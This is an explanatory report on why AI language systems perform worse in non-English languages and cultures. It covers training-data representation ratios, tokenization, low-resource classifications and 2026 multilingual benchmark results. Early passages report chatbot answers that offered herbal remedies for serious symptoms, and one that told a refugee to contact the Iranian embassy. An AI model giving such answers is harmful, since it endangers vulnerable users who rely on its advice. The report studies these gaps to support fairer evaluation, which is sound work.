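# Equitable performance of AI systems across languages and cultures: the argument from underrepresentation in training data

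## The argument in four premises, and what a reader needs to follow it

AI systems that handle language learn mostly from text in a few languages, above all English. They tend to work worse for people who use other languages or who live in places with little coverage in that text. Researchers, governments and companies cite this imbalance in training text as the main reason to run fairness evaluations in languages other than English and in non-Western settings. A fairness evaluation tests whether a system works comparably well for different groups of people, here groups that share a language or culture.

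Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, for example, describes a 2025 test prompt in which a person reports chest pain, night sweats and weight loss, and says they cannot see a doctor because they are undocumented. Every answer in a language other than English offered a list of herbal remedies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes withheld the list, flagged the symptoms as serious and advised professional care when answering in English, but it never did so in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish.

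That prompt comes from the project behind Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), a dataset of 120 prompts about what refugees and asylum seekers need to know. No real patient wrote it, and newer models have since replaced the three that the project's linguists tested. The English answers were also unreliable. They included the warning only some of the time, and a person who got the herbal list in English was no better off than one who got it in Pashto.

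Later models still show a difference between languages, on less dramatic questions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a June 2026 test in which six chatbots answered voters' questions about ten American states. In English, 71 percent of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent in Spanish. Most of the shortfall came from answers that got the central fact right but left out a detail the voter would need, such as a deadline or an exception.

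The argument that people build on such cases has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training data, the text from which a system learns, represents languages and cultures unequally.
2. This makes systems perform worse for the people concerned.
3. The resulting gaps are unfair.
4. Tests in English do not reveal them.

Therefore, developers and those who oversee them should evaluate systems in other languages and in non-Western contexts.

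Sources rely on different premises. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, a blog post of August 2026, argues from the first two: English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, and models will be less useful in languages that lack training data. Stanford's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind* also attributes the problem to data, then moves to premise 3 and calls the outcome "systematic exclusion". The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, addresses premise 4. It notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found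 a growing gap between English and all other languages in safety research.

Premise 1 mentions cultures as well as languages because a model can write good Farsi and still give advice that doesn't fit the user's circumstances. Linguists at Respond Crisis Translation found a Farsi answer that told a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy, which such a person should avoid. *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (2026), a Jakarta Post opinion piece based on its writer's own trials with three chatbots, similarly argues that chatbots write fluent Indonesian but reason from a Western perspective.

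### How a model learns from text

Developers build a language model in two broad stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. They gather text from books, articles and websites and, as Fortune (2025) describes, break it into short sequences. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the actual next piece gets a higher probability. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns spelling, grammar and much of the information about the world that the text contains.

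This procedure makes premise 2 plausible. Training reduces the average error over all the text, so a language that supplies a share *w* of the text has a weight of *w* in that average. If that share is one part in a thousand, a model could perform very poorly in the language with little effect on the average. Cross-lingual transfer, the use in one language of abilities or facts learned from text in another, can reduce this disadvantage. Sanmi Koyejo, the computer scientist whom Stanford interviewed, gives Spanish and Portuguese as a pair whose similarities a model can exploit. A small share of the data therefore makes a low score more likely but does not guarantee it.

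A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. The program that splits text into tokens is called a tokenizer, and one that is efficient on English may split other scripts into much smaller pieces. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) shows, using figures that date back to 2023, that ChatGPT needed many more tokens for the same content in non-Latin scripts. Since many services charge by the token, and a model produces its answer token by token, speakers of those languages could pay more and wait longer for the same answer.

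After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. English dominates this stage too. The datasets for teaching models to follow instructions are almost entirely in English, according to Peppin and colleagues, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that safety training is rarely done in other languages, and then only in a few well-resourced ones. In the chest-pain case, the warning appeared only in English, which looks like a post-training failure of this kind, though a test that records only answers cannot show which stage caused it.

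### What a score means and what a fairness evaluation compares

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, uses multiple-choice questions, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. Qwen3-32B-thinking, the best non-proprietary model in its comparison, scored 21.7 percentage points lower on average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more data. This gap is specific to those questions and that scoring rule. It does not mean that a Zulu speaker will get a wrong answer 21.7 percentage points more often in daily use, where people do not ask multiple-choice questions.

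Scoring free-text answers requires a human or machine judge and a rating scale. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani ran a small comparison that has all the parts of a fairness evaluation. They wrote 30 asylum scenarios in English, made matching Farsi versions, and gave both sets to three models. One of the two researchers, who is fluent in Farsi, then rated every answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe and compliant with a written policy).

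| Model | English | Farsi | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 0.55 |

The performance gap is the difference between a system's score in one language and its score in a reference language, usually English, on comparable tasks. All three models in the table have a gap, though one rater and 30 scenarios are too few to measure its size precisely. The gap is also a poor guide to quality. A system could close its gap by getting worse in English, and Gemini, despite its gap, scored higher in Farsi than Mistral Small did in English.

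A gap in scores can also come from the model that judges the answers. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that a judging model rated answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently below answers to the same questions in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To test whether the judge was merely biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher after being translated into Hindi, which suggests that the difference lay in their content.

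### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, speech or labelled data (data with annotations, such as the correct answer to each question) available for training and testing. The number of speakers does not reliably indicate whether a language is low-resource. In the Stanford interview, Koyejo contrasts Swahili, which has some 200 million speakers but too little digitised material, with Welsh, which has far fewer speakers but a long record of documentation and digital preservation.

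Places where people speak low-resource languages often lack computing power as well as training data. Peppin and colleagues describe this as a double bind, and they also list weak institutions and few paths into research as obstacles. When their organisation, Cohere Labs, recruited volunteers to write training examples, a group of 35 Burmese contributors started strongly and then withdrew as civil war broke out in Myanmar.

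Researchers define "low-resource" differently. *HealMed* sorts languages by the labelled datasets and digital text available for them, not by what any given model's pretraining data contained. *CLINIC* (2025), another medical test, has three tiers and puts Hindi in the top one and Russian in the middle one, although the web has far more Russian text than Hindi. The label is useful as a rough guide to where data is short, but it is a weaker guide to underrepresentation, which depends on how a language's share of the training data compares with a stated standard, such as its share of the world's speakers.

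### Two other complaints about AI and language

The argument is about AI systems performing worse for some groups, which people often confuse with AI systems stating prejudices about them. The chest-pain answers are worse, but they contain no slur or generalisation about Pashto speakers. A model could also repeat a stereotype about Afghans to an English reader in perfect English. An evaluator tests for stereotyping by changing the group mentioned in the prompt while keeping the language fixed, and for a performance gap by changing the language while keeping the content fixed. The likely causes also differ, since a model may learn a prejudice from plentiful text about a group and perform badly because there is too little text by that group. Taraaz rates factual accuracy and non-discrimination separately. The policy that Pakzad and Nissani used forbids an assistant to imply that all refugees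 share a religion, a region of origin or a level of education, but an answer can follow that rule and still get an appeal deadline wrong.

Lack of access is a different problem. Bouscaren (2026), in *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?*, reports on a chatbot for people in Kenya who do not have ready access to a search engine. A service like that can reach people whom other services miss, but that is not evidence that its answers are as good in Swahili as in English. A new phone and a fast connection would not have improved the chest-pain answers in Pashto. Poor access can also lead people to worse answers. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, point out that where internet access is intermittent, people turn to small models that run on a local machine, and those models did worst in the paper's tests outside English.

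### What follows if a premise fails

The premises are independent enough that one can fail while the rest stand, and the damage to the conclusion depends on which.

If text in some language turned out to be plentiful in the training data, premise 1 would be false for that language, and any performance gap would need another explanation. There would still be reason to test for a gap, since a bad answer does the same harm whatever its cause. Once someone has measured a gap, premises 3 and 4 can support the conclusion without premise 1. Training data matters most before anyone has measured, because it indicates where gaps are likely.

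Premise 2 can fail because there is little or no gap. Gabriel and colleagues asked matched medical questions in English and in Hausa, a language of tens of millions of people in northern Nigeria and the Sahel, and scored the answers from 2 (correct) down to −1 (actively harmful). Five small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A single frontier model, one of the most capable available, averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. The study is small, with 128 responses, but a second rater who worked blind also found this wide contrast. In a separate study of medical diagnosis, *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), OpenAI's o3 was the only model whose results showed no overall effect of language. If every model reached that point, there would be no gaps for premises 3 and 4 to apply to, and tests outside English would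 be needed only occasionally.

It can also fail if the gap is real but has a cause other than scarce data. Spanish is among the languages with the most data, yet the voters' questions produced a gap of 16 points. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute most of that gap to omission rather than missing knowledge. When prompts contained false claims about elections, the chatbots refuted them 91 percent of the time in English and 89 percent in Spanish. The comparison is imperfect because those claims had already drawn heavy news coverage and fact-checking. Still, if omission is the main problem, collecting more Spanish text may do little, and developers would do better to check whether their chatbots' Spanish answers are complete.

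Premise 3 is a moral claim, so no benchmark score can establish it. If it were false, the gaps would be ordinary shortcomings, like a missing product feature. A clinic in Kano would still want to know how its chatbot performs in Hausa before patients rely on it, but its reason would be safety. The argument would no longer show that anyone owes Hausa speakers equal service.

If premise 4 failed, English scores would predict scores in other languages, and an evaluator could apply a standard discount to the English result instead of testing each language separately. The election study shows why that is risky. In English, 89 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 84 percent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's were accurate and complete. In Spanish, GPT-5.5 fell to 82 percent, while Gemini fell by more than 20 points. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so the exact figures would shift on a second run, but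 a discount that fit one model would have been far off for the other.

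## What it means for a language to be underrepresented

According to premise 1, training data represents languages unequally. Some inequality is no surprise. Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers and Spanish 560 million, so nobody would expect equal amounts of text in the two. Underrepresentation therefore needs a standard of comparison. The usual one is the language's share of the world's population, which gives a simple ratio:

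*representation ratio = share of the data ÷ share of the world's population*

A ratio of 1 is parity, and by this standard any language with a lower ratio is underrepresented.

Developers seldom publish the make-up of their training data, so researchers often estimate a language's share from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies many pretraining datasets. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, lists Common Crawl shares and speaker counts for 30 languages. Dividing the speaker counts by a world population of about 8.2 billion gives the ratios in this table.

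| Language | Share of pages | Speakers | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.038% | 0.37 million | 0.0045% | 8.4 |
| German | 5.98% | 135 million | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 41.06% | 1.5 billion | 18.3% | 2.2 |
| Indonesian | 1.10% | 200 million | 2.4% | 0.45 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 370 million | 4.5% | 0.14 |
| Nepali | 0.053% | 32 million | 0.39% | 0.14 |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | 80 million | 0.98% | 0.01 |

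Relative to its number of speakers, German is more overrepresented than English. The crawl contains about seven times as many English pages as German ones, but English has eleven times as many speakers, many of whom learned it as a second language. Counting only native speakers would raise the ratio of pages to speakers far more for English than for German. Complaints about the dominance of English are about its volume, which gives it the most weight in training and which this ratio does not measure.

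Small departures from a ratio of 1 mean little because people who speak more than one language are counted more than once. A person who speaks both Nepali and English, for example, counts towards both languages, so the population shares of all languages add up to more than 100 percent, while the page shares cannot. This double counting may partly explain why the ratio for Spanish is 0.68, but it cannot explain a ratio of 0.14.

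The shares also depend on what one counts. Common Crawl's own statistics and the figures from Burkert and colleagues both use a program called CLD2 to label the language of each page, and the percentages include only the page's main language. CLD2 recognises 160 languages, so most of the world's 7,000 languages have no measurable share. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts websites instead of pages and gives English 49.5 percent and German 5.9 percent. The ratios become 2.7 for English and 3.6 for German, so German stays ahead. Website counts also miss some languages. OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026) estimates that 15 percent of sites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each, so a count that assigns one language to each site misses more than a third of all language versions.

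Burkert and colleagues warn that CLD2 probably undercounts Arabic substantially because of its many dialects and its script. They suspect the same of Khmer and other languages in non-Latin scripts. Even so, Arabic would reach parity only if the crawl contained about seven times as much of it as CLD2 finds.

### Choosing the standard

Measuring against population gives every person an equal claim on the training data. A company might prefer to measure against its users, since they are the people its product serves. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank analysis by Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), reports that in May 2025 ChatGPT had nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones. Measured against users, a language spoken mainly in poor countries would therefore need very little text to reach parity. But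 this standard is partly circular, because people have less reason to use a chatbot that works badly in their language. The analysis lists local data among the things poorer countries need to benefit from AI, along with affordable internet access, digital skills and computing power.

A standard based on need would give more weight to people with few other sources of information. The World Bank appeals to need when it argues that models often fall short where knowledge is hard to access, which is where they could matter most. Need is hard to quantify, though, because someone would have to decide how much weight to give a farmer's question about crop disease relative to a student's question about chemistry.

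In *Q2 2026 Update*, a report from the foundation that runs the Common Crawl archive, Skrenta (2026) writes that the dataset "should be representative of the open web" and describes work on languages that web datasets often overlook. But a crawl could match the open web exactly and still contain very little Nepali, because people have put little Nepali online.

A language can also be called underrepresented if it has less than some minimum amount of text, whatever its share. GDELT Project's *Translingual 2.0* describes some languages with petabytes of available text and others with a few tens of kilobytes, which is less than a short book. By this standard, Nepali is better represented than Icelandic because it has more pages, even though Icelandic's ratio is about 60 times Nepali's.

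Premises 2 and 3 need different standards of underrepresentation. Premise 2 is about how well a model performs, and a model learns from the text it gets regardless of how many people speak the language, so the relevant standard is the minimum. Premise 3 is about what people are owed, so it needs a standard based on the number of speakers. Showing that Nepali has too little text relative to its 32 million speakers gives a reason to call the distribution unfair, but does not show that a model has too little Nepali to learn from.

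### Rich and poor countries

The World Bank's 2026 analysis sorts languages by the income of the countries where people speak them. Mahler and colleagues find that the languages of high-income countries have substantial datasets, while languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have a significant shortage of data. The World Bank adds that the shortage affects even languages with hundreds of millions of speakers.

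The ratios fit this pattern. Based on figures from Burkert and colleagues, Japanese, Finnish and Czech all have ratios above 3, while Khmer has 0.04. One likely cause is that people who cannot get online do not write web pages. According to Mahler and colleagues, a five-gigabyte mobile data package in low-income countries would cost an average household nearly half of what it has left after buying food. Ta and Turner Lee (2023), in *How language gaps constrain generative AI development*, also trace scarce text to limited access to digital services.

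A language can be underrepresented even when its speakers are wealthy. Malta is a wealthy member of the European Union, but Maltese makes up only 0.003 percent of pages, and its ratio is about 0.5. Maltese speakers can also use English online, and a language has little text online when its speakers write in another one.

### The six classes of Joshi and colleagues

Many researchers describe a language's position with a classification that predates the era of chatbots. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted nearly 2,500 languages by how much unlabelled and labelled data each had. They estimated unlabelled text, the kind used in pretraining, from the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data from the number of datasets in two large research catalogues. Of two unnamed languages they compared, one had 29 million native speakers,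 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogue entries, while the other had 18 million native speakers, 5,500 articles and two entries.

| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
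| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, German |

The classes show how much material exists in a language, regardless of how many people speak it. Indonesian and Hebrew are both in class 3, although Indonesian has many times more speakers.

The taxonomy is also dated. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) gives Slovene, an official language of the European Union, as an example of class 0, whose languages supposedly have exceptionally limited resources. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) uses the classes but proposes revising them with data from Common Crawl, which covers far more text than Wikipedia. Burkert and colleagues call the classes stale and use them only as a secondary check. They place Khmer, which the taxonomy put in class 1, in the middle of their three tiers, partly because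 it is Cambodia's sole national language and has its own web presence that English has not displaced.

Researchers who still use the classes sometimes apply them loosely. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) places Hausa in classes 3 to 4 because of its international media presence, which is not one of the two counts the taxonomy uses.

### How much of the text is usable

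A language's page count includes some pages that are actually in another language. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) warns that such labeling errors can severely contaminate the data for low-resource languages. Of every million pages in Common Crawl, about one is in Fijian and about 410,000 are in English. If a program mistook one English page in 100,000 for Fijian, it would add about four English pages for every genuine Fijian one, and the "Fijian" collection would be about 80 percent English.

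Language identification programs make many errors on web text. For *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), more than 80 volunteers labelled web text in 109 language varieties, and the researchers ran eight identification programs on it. They scored each program from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines how much of a language's text it finds with how often its labels are right. GlotLID, the program with the broadest coverage, scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers. CLD2, the program used for the Common Crawl shares, scored 79.3 on the web text, but it covers only 68 of the 109 varieties. The researchers used existing programs to find pages for the volunteers, so the test leaves out text that none of those programs recognised.

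Correctly labelled text can still cover a narrow range of subjects. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that most of the available training text for many low-resource languages is religious, because Bible translations exist in more than 1,000 languages. A model that learned a language from scripture would learn the word for "covenant" but perhaps not the one for "dosage". The imbalance gets worse because developers train language identification programs on the same religious text, and one such program, GlotLID, tends to pick out more of it when sorting web pages.

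Machine-made text inflates the counts further. A page machine-translated from English into Khmer adds to Khmer's share but mostly repeats what English pages already contain, along with any translation errors. Text that models write from scratch may be worse. Adjovi and colleagues asked two models from 2024 and 2025 to write in Fongbe, which about 2 million people speak in Benin. GlotLID classified 53 percent of GPT-4o Mini's answers and 63 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's as Fongbe, and most often labelled the rest English, Yoruba or French. Some of those labels may be wrong, but anyone collecting the answers as Fongbe text would have to filter them first.

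### Pretraining, post-training and benchmarks

A language can be well represented at one stage of a model's development and poorly represented at another. Czech and Indonesian each have a larger share of Common Crawl, a source of pretraining data, than Korean or Arabic. According to Burkert and colleagues, however, every leading developer does dedicated post-training and evaluation in Korean and Arabic, while Czech and Indonesian do not get the same investment. More Czech web pages would not make up for a lack of Czech examples of good answers and proper refusals.

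A language can also be underrepresented in benchmarks. M-GATE leaves out Kurdish because it has two competing standards, two writing systems and no single authority on grammar. That is sensible for a grammar test, which needs undisputed answers. But if other test designers follow similar rules, Kurdish speakers will have little evidence about how well any model serves them, however much Kurdish is in its training data.

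### Languages that are hard to count

Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but one of the lowest ratios of text to speakers of any large language, because Filipinos do much of their online writing in English. Burkert and colleagues conclude that models are probably trained on less Tagalog than Khmer, which has 17 million speakers. Their figures show slightly more Tagalog (0.010 percent, against 0.009 percent for Khmer), but Khmer is probably undercounted, which could reverse the order. The Philippines may be much better represented than Tagalog, since English pages by Filipinos also describe life there. Filipinos who are comfortable in English can draw on those pages through a chatbot, so the scarcity of Tagalog text mainly disadvantages those who aren't.

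English has 41 percent of pages, but that figure does not show how many are in African American English or Chicano English, two varieties that Ta and Turner Lee consider at risk of underrepresentation. They make the same point about Kiezdeutsch, a variety of German that young people from immigrant families speak in cities. Speakers of a dialect may thus be underrepresented even when their language is overrepresented. Varieties of Arabic are even harder to count, because people who know the language disagree about where one variety ends and another begins. In the *CommonLID* project, volunteers gave two different labels to 2,043 lines, and for 1,218 of them both labels were kinds of Arabic. Nobody can calculate a reliable ratio for Egyptian Arabic from labels like these.

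People also mix languages within a conversation or a sentence. CLD2 can detect up to three languages on a page, but Common Crawl's percentages count only the main one, so a page that is mostly English with some Hindi adds nothing to Hindi's share. Researchers have begun to test identification programs on mixed text, including text in 13 language pairs in *DIVERS-Bench* (2025). Even with a perfect program, researchers would have to decide whether to count a half-Hindi, half-English sentence as Hindi, as English or as a variety of its own.

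An unwritten language has no share of any text collection, and more web crawling cannot change that. Its speakers need systems that learn from recorded speech, so its representation would be measured in hours of audio. Some written languages are nearly as hard to collect text for. The GDELT Project points out that certain scripts are not yet in Unicode, the standard that lets computers exchange text.

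### Estimating what developers do not disclose

Adjovi and colleagues report that neither OpenAI nor Google discloses how much of its training data is in each language. They suspect that GPT-4o Mini wrote more usable Hausa and Fongbe than Gemini 2.5 Flash because it was trained on more text in both languages, but they cannot check this. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) found only two models with both public parameters and published language shares, BLOOMZ and EuroLLM. Olmo and Apertus, which are also open, do not provide a detailed breakdown.

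Qian and Scherrer therefore propose an estimate based on tokens. A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, and its builders usually fill it with the strings that occur most often in a large sample of text. A language with plenty of text in that sample should get many tokens of its own, while a rare one has to make do with a few short pieces. The researchers run a sample of a language through the tokenizer and calculate:

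*token activation rate = distinct tokens that appear in the sample ÷ tokens in the whole vocabulary*

For one model in the Qwen family, 3,000 Arabic text samples used 2,469 different tokens out of 151,669, a rate of 1.63 percent.

They then compared the rates with the published shares for ten languages in each model. The two rankings had an agreement score of 0.77 for BLOOMZ and 0.67 for EuroLLM, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The rate can roughly separate languages with more data from those with less, but it can't be used to estimate the shares accurately. English has about 430 times as much of BLOOMZ's training data as Gujarati, but its token activation rate is only 1.6 times as high. Tamil has seven times as much data as Gujarati but a lower rate. The method also measures only the tokenizer, so two models that share one get identical rates even if their developers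 trained them on different text.

The published shares for BLOOMZ also show how far a training set can differ from the web. Arabic makes up 4.65 percent of BLOOMZ's data, seven times its share of the 2026 crawl, giving it a representation ratio of about 1.0. Tamil's share of the data is ten times its share of the crawl. Premise 1 is secure for the open web, at least for languages as far below parity as Arabic and Nepali. For a closed model, it remains an inference from the web to a dataset that outsiders cannot inspect. The developer may have added Nepali text from other sources or filtered out most of the Nepali pages, and Nepali's share of Common Crawl would be 0.053 percent either way.

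## How much worse AI systems perform in other languages

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Outsiders cannot inspect its training data, but they can test how well it works. Several teams did so in 2026, and their results vary greatly between models. On one set of medical exam questions in *HealMed*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a closed model, answered 91 percent correctly in both English and Zulu. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), answered 85 percent correctly in English but only 20 percent in Zulu. Closed and open-weight models need separate figures because an average of these two results would not describe either model.

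### From English into another language and back

Burkert and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. Their benchmark, M-GATE, covers 30 languages and 53 models that 13 developers released between May 2024 and June 2026. They tested many of the models both with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The team works for RWS, a localization company with a commercial interest in where AI translation fails. The team keeps the test sentences private to prevent developers from training on them, so outsiders cannot rerun the test.

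The main task is round-trip translation. A model translates an English sentence into, say, Fijian. In a separate request, without seeing the original, the same model translates the Fijian back into English. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then compare the two English sentences and rate how much of the meaning survived. A rating of 5 means that all the key meaning is there, 3 that something substantial is lost, such as a quantity or an implication, and 1 that the key meaning is gone. The published score puts the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1:

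*score = (average rating − 1) ÷ 4*

Because the judging models read only English, this procedure avoids the persistent problem of finding judges who can assess languages such as Fijian. To check the models' ratings, three professional linguists rated 300 of the sentence pairs. The linguists' average ratings correlated at 0.78 with the models' ratings, which is at least as high as the linguists' agreement with one another. The correlation was no weaker for low-resource languages.

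The models translated the same English sentences into all 29 target languages, so the languages' scores are comparable. Averaged over all models, German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. These correspond to about 4.5 and 2.2 on the original scale, where a 2 means that a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong. The scores come from the 50 hardest of 100 sentences. Many of these depend on implied meaning or on who did what, and in a typical failure "she dismissed his concerns" comes back as "the concerns were dismissed". Simple requests would keep their meaning more often.

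Models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table gives mean scores across nine high-resource languages and across ten low-resource languages, calculated from Burkert and colleagues' published scores for each language. It also lists two of the low-resource languages separately.

| Model | Access | High-resource | Low-resource | Kinyarwanda | Fijian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | Closed | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
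| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | Closed | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max, high reasoning | Open | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | Open | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

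In high-resource languages, these models perform similarly. In low-resource ones, the best closed models do much better than the open-weight models, but a closed model can still score poorly. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells as a small, cheap model, scored 0.92 in German, slightly above GPT-5.5, but 0.04 in Fijian. A company that chose a chatbot's model on price and tested it only in German would not see this gap.

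Reasoning can also narrow the gap. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 in German and 0.50 in Fijian. With high reasoning, it still scored 0.91 in German but improved to 0.65 in Fijian. Reasoning makes answers slower and more expensive, so Fijian speakers have to wait longer and pay more for an improvement, while German speakers get equally good results without it.

Scores rise with a language's share of web text (a correlation of 0.86), but they also depend on the language itself. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning scored 0.92 in Icelandic and only 0.77 in Indonesian, although the web has far more pages in Indonesian. One likely reason is that Indonesian uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". When a test sentence depends on that distinction, even a perfect Indonesian translation may not contain enough information to recover it. Finnish and Basque also use one pronoun for both, and they too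 scored below 0.8. Fijian and Quechua share this feature, which suggests that some of their shortfall would remain even with a flawless translator. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use their scores to separate a model's ability from the difficulty of conveying meaning between English and a given language.

### A grammar test built to be hard

The other task in M-GATE produced a much bleaker figure. A model sees one sentence and says whether it contains a grammar or spelling problem. Professional linguists wrote the sentences around rules that English lacks. One Finnish example has *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand", where the correct form is *Thaimaahan*. Each language has 50 sentences with an error and 50 without, and the score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

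*MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]*

TP is the number of errors the model caught, and FN is the number it missed. TN is the number of correct sentences it accepted, and FP is the number it wrongly flagged. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, caught 78 percent of the errors but also flagged 42 percent of the correct sentences. In a set of 100 sentences, half of them with errors, TP would be 39, FN 11, TN 29 and FP 21. The formula then gives 0.37, close to the model's average of 0.36 across languages. Of the 53 models, 29 did no better than chance.

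These numbers are less alarming than they look because the sentences are not typical. The linguists could submit only sentences that had fooled at least two of five trial models, and the researchers then kept the hardest. On errors that had not gone through this selection, the models they rechecked scored between 0.68 and 0.94, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. The grammar scores also don't measure the performance gap between languages, because each language has its own sentences and their difficulty isn't matched across languages.

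Half the sentences contained an error, but the models flagged only 45 percent of them as faulty. Burkert and colleagues suggest that native speakers often make many of these errors, so models have seen them in training and treat them as normal. A chatbot used to proofread a formal letter is therefore likely to miss subtle mistakes.

### Four languages in a row

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) uses a longer chain of translations. Its benchmark has 200 texts, including research abstracts, slang and passages with implied meanings. A model translates each text through four languages before returning it to English. The African route runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Six other routes cover Europe and Asia.

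A judging model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the result with the original. It deducts 1 point for a small flaw, 5 for a significant change of meaning and 25 for a critical error such as invented content. The table shows the percentage of texts that reached 80 points, a common pass mark for translations.

| Model | Access | Three high-resource routes | African route | South American route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
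| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 97.0 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | Open | 89.0 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | Open | 89.5 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| GLM-5, reasoning | Open | 89.8 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2, reasoning | Open | 84.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, no reasoning | Open | 81.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Of the 22 configurations tested, 16 averaged below 8 percent across the last two routes. Qwen3-235B, one of the worst performers, does not officially support Quechua or Amharic, but a user who types in either language may not know that.

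Gemini 3 Flash was the only closed model in the comparison, so we can't infer much from its lead about closed models in general. Other closed models might do better. In the single-language test by Burkert and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both clearly beat Gemini 3 Flash in Quechua and Guarani.

A long route also makes moderate weakness look like total failure. Each text goes through five translations. If each translation had an independent 90 percent chance of leaving the text acceptable, 59 percent of texts (0.9⁵) would pass at the end. At 50 percent per translation, only 3 percent would. A model that translates Hausa passably half the time could therefore score near zero. The high-resource routes have the same number of translations, so the difference between routes is real, but the test cannot show which language on a route lowered the score.

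### Whether errors can cancel out

A well-known weakness of round-trip translation, which Harold Somers set out in 2005, is that a bad translation can still produce a good result. Suppose a system translates "it's raining cats and dogs" word for word into another language and then back the same way. The English comes back perfect, but the translation would baffle a reader of the other language. A good translation can also produce a bad result if the system garbles the text when translating it back.

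Skorobogat and colleagues tested this with 60 sentences designed to cause such trouble, including idioms, words with several meanings and sudden changes of tone. They ran the sentences along the same eight routes. The models ranked in nearly the same order as in the main test, with rank correlations from 0.78 to 0.96 depending on the category of text. They also noticed that strong models tend to carry an awkward phrase back into English instead of tidying it up, so the judge can see the problem.

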